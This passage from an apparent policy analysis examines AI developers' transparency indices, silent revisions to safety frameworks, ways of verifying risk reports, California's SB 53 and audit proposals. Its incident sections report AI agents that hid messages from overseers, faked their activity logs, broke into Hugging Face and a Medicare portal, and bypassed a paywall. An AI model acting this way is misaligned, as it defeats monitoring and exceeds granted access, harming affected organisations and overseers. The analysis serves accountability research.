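The index team invited 23 companies to take part. Seven wrote their own reports, half as many as in 2024. The team used public documents to compile reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere, have no score. They declined or did not reply, and one said it was too busy.

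Two members of the team scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

For the six companies that did not submit reports, the team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On average, the agent found information on 13 indicators per company that the human searchers had missed, and missed information on eight that they had found. People reviewed everything it retrieved, because some of it only looked relevant. The experiment suggests that ordinary searches by journalists or customers would overlook much of what companies have technically made public.

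Companies that compiled their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the team compiled. Part of this gap reflects effort, since a company can publish something new in its report or point to an obscure page, but part probably reflects a real difference in openness. Companies that compiled their own reports also scored higher on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or terms of use, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5.

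### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but much of the drop came from a change in which companies were included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged only about 22 points. Nine companies appeared in both editions, and Wan and colleagues give both years' totals for eight of them.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
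|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the eight | 53 | 47 | −6 |

AI21 Labs, the ninth, fell slightly. Keeping the companies the same therefore removes about two-thirds of the headline fall.

The 2025 edition was also the first to update the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The team kept nine unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones, and added 55. Many indicators became stricter. A company could once get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but it now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published as much as before could therefore lose points. A few became easier because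 the team now asks for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

The 2024 score was unusually high. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the reports they wrote for that edition. Some of the apparent improvement in 2024 therefore came from CRFM asking companies for reports. Mistral wrote its own report that year but not in 2025, so its 37-point fall may partly reflect the missing report. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports both times, so their falls are stronger evidence that they disclosed less.

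Comparing answers to the same question gives the best evidence of a real decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used to train its earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. It also published no technical report for Llama 4 and no list of forbidden model behaviours, though it had provided such a list for Llama 2.

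Meta and OpenAI clearly became less open about their newer models, but the evidence doesn't show that transparency across the industry fell by 17 points in a year.

Part of IBM's rise in score may come from learning how to answer, since almost all its answers followed the format of the sample answers the team supplied. The Stanford centre also has partnerships with IBM and Google, though the team says these did not affect the scores. The information IBM disclosed is useful in any case.

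These results cover models from the first half of 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before the EU could enforce its rules. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's mandatory training summaries to raise later scores. Many developers have so far published summaries with little detail, which suggests the rise will be smaller than expected.

### Evidence for the White House commitments

The index team chose its own questions, so a company can reasonably object that it never agreed to disclose its water use, for example. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that objection by scoring companies against their own promises.

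The researchers divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence on every indicator that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, usually about its main model. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. They discussed the rest with their co-authors until they agreed.

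The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
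| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight areas, by either of the two figures Wang and colleagues give. Their summary gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while their table of scores gives 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the table.

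The highest score, for marking audio and image output, is misleading because companies that don't make audio or image models got full credit. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. Belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute was also enough to earn every company a point for joining an information-sharing forum.

The commitment on public reporting is the most relevant to risk reports. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and all except Apple listed inappropriate uses, but only seven discussed societal risks and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Even OpenAI got no point for reporting its model's limitations.

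A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights as promised, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Silence is also easier to justify here than elsewhere, since a detailed account of security could help a thief. However, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed the measures they take against theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

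Another problem is that the commitments refer to "protecting children" without saying what would count as doing so. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse. Companies can keep a promise this vague by doing very little, so the scores on it don't mean much.

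Wang and colleagues also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first signatories averaged 69%, while those that joined two months later averaged 45%, even though both groups had had more than a year to publish evidence. The early signatories were probably already doing roughly what the commitments described.

They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's role, and require a public report on progress. The reporting requirement would help most in interpreting the zeros, because readers could then treat a missing answer as a failure to report.

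The two studies share two senior researchers and a method, so they are not fully independent, but their rankings are very different. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments and seventh on the index. IBM came first on the index but got only 53% on the commitments, with zero for red-teaming. Companies score well on the index by describing how they built their models, and on the White House study by showing evidence of safety policies and tests. Large frontier developers disclose more about their safety policies and tests than about how they built their models.

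### Changes to safety frameworks

Neither study tracks what happens to a commitment after a company publishes it. A safety framework can change several times, and a reader who saw an early version may not notice that a later version has dropped a commitment. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers tell readers about such changes.

Suppose Marlow's framework says an outside laboratory *will* test every model before release, and a new version says a laboratory *may* do so. Under Zhu's definition, this change is material because it weakens an obligation. A change is also material if it alters a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who carries it out, what they must disclose, or what happens as a result. Rewording that changes none of these is not material.

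Zhu then looked at what the company published about the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and put each material change into one of three groups:

- It is announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Marlow might write that it no longer promises an outside test for every model.
- It is partly announced if the account mentions the subject but not the direction or substance. Marlow might write that it has "updated its approach to outside testing".
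- It is silent if the account doesn't mention the subject at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company did not clearly announce:

silent revision rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Zhu calls this the strict reading. On the lenient reading, only the fully silent changes count.

Zhu found 42 material changes between the original "Beta" version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 2. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not mention ten. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (10 + 14) / 42 = 0.57. The lenient rate counts only the changes OpenAI did not mention and is 10 / 42 = 0.24.

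OpenAI's changelog for version 2 announced that the company may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. None of the changelog's 12 items mentioned a less controversial change, to outside access. The Beta version had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing, but version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.

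### Results across companies

Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. The study found 12 revisions in all, and the companies gave some account of eight of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
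| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
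| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu excludes them from the rate because there was nothing to compare the changes with. This is reasonable, but it leaves the company that explained least out of the headline figure. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate from 64% to about 71%.

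The rate also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. A changelog that covers a whole section in one line will miss more changes if the section contains ten commitments than if it contains two. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Long explanations could still omit changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained at length why it was loosening its promises to pause development unilaterally. But it did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish a general pattern.

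Anthropic is also the only developer that publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. It published them for five revisions, but not for the large one that produced version 3.0. Zhu checked one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned.

### Whether companies hide the bad news

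Of the 306 material changes that Zhu found to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened even if it also became stronger in some way, but the share is still 70% without those cases. If the 173 new commitments are counted as changes too, the 75% falls to just under half.

Companies were less clear about changes that weakened their promises than about changes that strengthened them. On the strict reading, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of a change about as often in both cases, but were vaguer about its direction when they were weakening a promise. Microsoft, for example, went from discussing improvements to its framework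 every six months to doing so at least every 12 months, which its changelog described as "adjusting the update cadence".

The omissions could be deliberate, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Companies also failed to clearly announce 62% of their new commitments, which they had no obvious reason to hide. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs describe a revision by theme and lose track of individual promises. That would explain many of the omissions, but not why companies are less likely to clearly announce weakenings than strengthenings. That comparison also includes only 54 strengthenings, and changes within one revision are not independent, so the statistical test probably overstates the strength of the result.

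### Who did the coding

All the coders except the author, Zhu, were language models. A Claude model first coded 710 commitments, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of those decisions. Claude models then repeated the work to test its reliability. The repeat runs mostly agreed on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 cases, and they agreed less with Zhu on whether the company had announced the change. Agreement on this question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

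After the repeat runs, Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The published range for the lenient rate, 26% to 35%, doesn't account for disagreement between coders, so the 30% figure is much less certain than that range suggests.

Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputes, and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic, whose frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes, also makes the models. These facts don't show bias, and Zhu has released the texts and codes for others to check. The study would be considerably stronger if people independently coded even the 50-case sample.

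### A list of every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, and the EU Code of Practice requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a general explanation and leave readers to find the individual changes.

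Marlow might justify the change by saying that outside tests had become too slow. In the list, it would have to state that "will test every model" had become "may test". Marlow already knows what it changed, so making the list should take little work compared with rewriting the framework.

Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty. It would make omissions hard, but it gives a typing correction the same prominence as a dropped promise and does not always make the direction of a change clear. A list alone makes omissions easier, because the company decides which changes are material enough to include. Requiring both would be better, because readers could start with the list and use the redline to check that nothing was missing.

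Such a duty would also need to cover edits made without a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a document under the same web address or version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes.

### Where the three studies agree

All three studies found large differences between companies that face similar pressures. IBM met every upstream indicator, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. Anthropic publishes redlines, while xAI published no account of its revisions. Secrecy and cost may justify some gaps, but they can't explain why one company discloses information that another says is impossible to disclose or doesn't try to.

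The studies also suggest that companies disclose favourable information more readily. In both scoring exercises, companies reported far more on capabilities than on safety tests, and Zhu found that they announced stronger promises more clearly than weaker ones. Zhu's evidence is the weakest because it depends on the strict reading.

None of the three studies checked whether the disclosures were true. The researchers would have needed access to the companies' records, staff or models to do that, and they relied instead on what the companies had chosen to disclose. IBM gets the point for its seven test scores whether or not it ran the test properly. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI and Microsoft for saying that they had secure research environments, but did not inspect them. A developer that lists every change to its framework would have a silent revision rate of zero even if it ignored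 the framework.

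## How reports are checked

Checking a risk report can mean three things. Checking for completeness means asking whether the report exists and has all its required parts. A developer could publish everything that researchers look for, and list every change to its safety framework, without telling the truth. Checking for truth means finding out whether the tests, decisions and safeguards happened as the company describes them. Checking for adequacy means judging whether the risk management is good enough, regardless of how honestly the company describes it.

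Suppose Marlow's release report on its model Osprey includes every item SB 53 requires of a large developer. In the section on outside assessment, Marlow writes that an independent laboratory tested the finished model and found it below the company's danger threshold for biological weapons. The laboratory ran that test in April, on an earlier version. In May, Marlow trained Osprey further, and its own staff repeated the test. The new score was above the threshold, and Marlow left that result out of the report.

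An official with a checklist would pass this report because it is complete, even though its most important statement is false. Someone would need either the May result or the name of the version the laboratory received to discover this. If Marlow had stopped training in April, the statement would be true, but the test might still have been too easy to show what Osprey can do.

### Who could catch Marlow

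| Means of checking | Who does it in 2026 | What they can see | Who pays | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official review of filings | California's Office of Emergency Services, the EU's AI Office | Summaries in California, full Model Reports in the EU | The public | Completeness, and some of adequacy in the EU |
| Legal demands | California's attorney general, the EU's AI Office | Internal documents, and in the EU also the model | The public | Truth, and adequacy in the EU |
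| Outside tests before release | Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, government institutes | Whatever the developer grants | Donors, governments or the developer | Truth of test results, and some of adequacy |
| Whistleblowing | Employees | What their jobs let them see | The employee, if the employer retaliates | Truth, and often adequacy |
| Outside reading and testing | Watchdogs, universities, journalists | Published documents and released products | Donors, universities, publishers | Completeness, and contradictions between documents |

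Official review would probably miss the false statement. The OECD checks only that answers are complete and links work, and SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to test what developers send it. The AI Office would get samples of Osprey's answers, but Marlow could take those samples from the April test.

A legal demand is more likely to uncover a withheld result. If the attorney general subpoenaed every result of Osprey's biological tests, Marlow would have to hand over the May score or break the law. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and a company can answer slowly or narrowly.

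California has subpoena power, but it still felt it had to sue OpenAI during its investigation of the company, and it says it still lacks a full list of the incidents OpenAI knew about. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Seven weeks later, the Attorney General told a court that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI maintains that it has been transparent.

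### Tests by outsiders before release

An outside laboratory can run a test and compare its result with the developer's. SecureBio's virology score for an earlier version of Astra was close enough to OpenAI's to support the company's account, though the two organisations treated refusals differently. SecureBio also judged the adequacy of refusals unfavourably, finding that OpenAI's previous model refused far fewer high-risk biology prompts than the best models do.

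Government institutes have also found faults. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, working with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement, tested the security of the newly released ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. It found an attack that took control of the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. The public learned of this because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

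The credibility of an outside evaluation depends on the evaluator's terms of access as well as its findings. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning and gave it information that outsiders rarely get, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. There is no sign that they changed the findings, but a report that the developer could have blocked still deserves slightly less weight than an independent one.

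SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but the developer chooses the assessor, the model version to be tested, the number of days allowed for testing and usually the terms of publication. Assessors also need the developer's goodwill, either to be hired again or, if they work unpaid, to get access to the next model.

Marlow's laboratory did honest work, and its result became misleading only when Marlow applied it to a different model. A release report could help prevent this by stating exactly which version each outside tester examined, when they tested it, and whether the company had a right to approve what they wrote. The laboratory could then publicly confirm those facts without revealing anything sensitive.

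Evaluators can also examine a company after something has gone wrong. METR wrote an independent report on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that a "swarm" of agents inside OpenAI's systems had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs make it harder to check whether a report is true, because investigators normally start with the logs.

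METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A release report could describe such an arrangement accurately even if it were inadequate, so developers should not be the only ones to judge whether it is good enough.

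### Employees who know

The quickest way to learn about Osprey's May result would be from the person who ran the test, whom SB 53 protects. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, and let them report to the attorney general, federal regulators or managers (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk (California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*).

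The act's definition would probably exclude other people who might know, such as a programmer who came across the May score while fixing a database, or the staff of the outside laboratory, who know better than anyone which version they tested. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, earlier drafts of the bill protected contractors, but late amendments removed that protection. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics had wanted wider eligibility and stronger safeguards.

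California's general employment law already protects employees who report a breach of the law, so a programmer who reported a false statement would have some protection. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the whole scheme. Protection is weaker for people who report dangers that break no rule, and for people who are not employees.

The remedies are also limited. An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can get only a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). That is a weak incentive to report for someone who may never work at a frontier laboratory again. The attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports, due in 2027, should at least show whether anyone has used the scheme.

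### Readers outside the company

Watchdogs and academics can compare a developer's public documents with one another. The Midas Project did this and found that OpenAI's release reports lacked the risk tiers OpenAI had promised in its framework. Outsiders could not find a problem with Osprey this way, because Marlow's framework and release report agree.

Outside researchers can also test a released model. Developers' terms of use often forbid the kind of testing that safety research involves, and researchers who do it may lose their accounts or be threatened with legal action. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended a "safe harbor", a legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. SB 53 includes much of what their report recommended, but not the safe harbor.

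In the summer of 2026, the most important outside check came from Hugging Face, a victim of the intrusion. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of an escape for weeks. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a duty to report depends on their monitoring.

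### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, seven months before the one about risk tiers. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released the week before. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

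OpenAI's framework requires a model with High cyber capability to have special safeguards against deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, and doing so had been against state law since January.

OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It interpreted the framework as requiring them only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI had tested for such autonomy using proxies and found none, and its internal Safety Advisory Group confirmed the result. The company conceded that the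 framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the meaning.

Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

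OpenAI explained its unclear promise in the same document that announced the release, when it had most to gain from a lenient reading, although that reading may be what its staff meant all along. It could have amended the framework beforehand, as the Midas Project argued, and SB 53 would then have required it to publish and justify the change. If nobody can measure the autonomy condition well, a cautious company would apply the safeguards anyway, just as OpenAI applied the High rating without firm evidence.

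The good-faith defence in California's SB 53 covers a developer's false statements, but not its failure to comply with its own framework.

Nobody has publicly settled the dispute. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it had announced no finding by early December. The allegation is plausible but unproven, and OpenAI admits that the text at issue is unclear.

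### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought any case seeking penalties under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. In November it sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, not SB 53.

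The state relies on older laws rather than SB 53, even though it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a breach of an SB 53 framework. The older laws are broader because they let a court order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and don't require the state to show that the attack meets SB 53's definitions. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that other statutes forbid, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

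Private groups have taken the same route. SB 53 gives them no right to sue, as the National Law Review notes. In November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) requests a court order, not money. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under that law have to show that they lost money or property.

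According to reports in September, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). It can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. The European Commission had sent its requests for information but had not opened a formal investigation by 4 December.

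All of these cases are about a highly visible attack and its consequences. No authority has yet penalised a frontier developer for an incomplete or untrue risk report.

### Which duty covered the 2026 incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began publishing other cases of its agents misbehaving. Fortune counted 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The state's complaint later gave a total of 27. That is still far below the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, though the two figures may not count the same kind of event.

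In one case, on 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government may also have caused some of the delay before the public heard of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts obtained by the press show delays and worries inside the government.

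It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to speak up sooner:

- SB 53 covers unauthorised access to a developer's model weights when someone is hurt, but not unauthorised access by a model to somebody else's system. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion.
- New York's and Illinois's laws start in January 2027 and use similar definitions.
- The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might fit the event, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models under test.
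- American securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but only once they decide that it is material to investors.
- State laws on data breaches depend on the exposure of personal information, and OpenAI says it found no sign of that.

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, reach the same conclusion about American law in general. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour causes a data breach, a loss to investors or consumers, or some other specific trigger. Even where the AI rules apply, companies report to an office in Sacramento or Brussels. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which had the most urgent need to know.

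It is harder to say whether California's rules covered the Hugging Face attack. Politico reported that they did not, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, finds the answer "far from clear", and that seems the better view. SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that agents faked their own activity logs, which looks much like what that rule describes.

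The act excludes deception during a test only if the test was designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not seem to cover the episode. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. It is harder to tell whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the act does not specify how to measure that.

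The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a confidential report anyway. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law. The anonymised figures due from 2027 may not show whether any particular company is doing so.

Lawmakers left this gap partly by choice. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

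OpenAI opposed both bills, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask for a stronger SB 53. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach would probably meet that definition, but an agent that damaged a system without putting confidential information at risk might not. Legislators should therefore widen the wording.

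### What California has to decide

In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. A state that regulates too early may lock in bad rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 requires companies to produce evidence now so that later laws can be better. That works only if somebody verifies the evidence, and the researchers name three choices California has to make at the start.

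Open questions include which companies the law should cover and how much detail a safety framework needs. The amount of detail largely determines what anyone can check. If Marlow's framework promised an outside test of the final version before every release, relying on the April test would clearly breach it. But more detail also has a drawback, because tests go out of date quickly.

California also has to decide how to sort the incidents it hears about. The advocacy groups' complaint cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. If the state widened its definitions as OpenAI suggests, the Office of Emergency Services would need a quick way to tell serious incidents, such as an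 attack on a hospital, from minor ones, such as a bypassed paywall.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 by building up the supply of evaluators, ensuring the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. The Medicare case supports their point about incidents particularly well.

The group has first-hand knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason to read its work with some care. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that first proposed "trust but verify" for California, so he is partly judging his own idea. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings.

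### Proposals for independent audits

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California has begun preparing for something similar. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether evaluators should work permanently inside the leading companies and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

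PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. On 7 December, California legislators introduced a group of AI bills, including AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which the Assembly's speaker supports. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been, expecting its sponsors to fix some technical faults. The legislature may still change the bills a great deal.

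The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require more checking of larger companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, any developer above a computing threshold would have to publish information and report incidents. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. A licensed verification organisation would continuously assess the roughly five companies above $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

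Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. Suppose a permanent team of auditors costs $10 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 2% for one that takes in $500 million, which is about the level at which California counts a developer as large. Neither figure includes the time of the company's own staff. Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act deal with this difference in burden reasonably well.

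Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem. Evaluators mostly work on behalf of the companies whose systems they audit, and Khari Johnson's article for CalMatters reports that California is still trying to resolve the conflicts of interest this creates. Illinois bars fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor may still soften a report to keep a client. A state could remove that temptation by assigning auditors from its registry and collecting the fees itself. Auditors inside a company would see far more than visitors do, including results like Osprey's in May. But working alongside the people they audit could weaken their independence, so the state would need to rotate them.

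Auditors also can't examine everything a general-purpose model might do, and there is no agreed standard for deciding that a model is safe enough. These limits are a good reason to doubt any certificate that a model is safe enough, but a much weaker objection to auditing whether a developer's report is true. An auditor with access to Marlow's test records could see, without any theory of AI risk, that the laboratory had the April version and that a higher score followed in May.

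The shortage of auditors may limit all these plans for some years. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. That number doesn't measure the size of the field, and many of the signatories may not want to audit anyone. Laboratories, regulators and the non-profits that now test models also want these people. Fewer people can design a test for a new biological threat than can check whether records are true, so a state with few qualified people could let ordinary auditors check the records and keep its specialists for designing tests.

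## Does publication reduce risk?

Legislative staff at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill that relies on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety". But a risk report can be complete and true without making anyone safer. For publication to reduce risk, five things have to hold:

1. Developers know things about the risks of their models that other people don't.
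2. A duty to report brings that knowledge out.
3. Someone who is able to act on the report reads and understands it.
4. That person's response changes what developers do.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than the reporting costs.

A weakness in any of the first four premises weakens the whole argument. If each held for 80% of dangerous findings, independently of the others, only about 41% of those findings would change what a developer did.

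### What developers know

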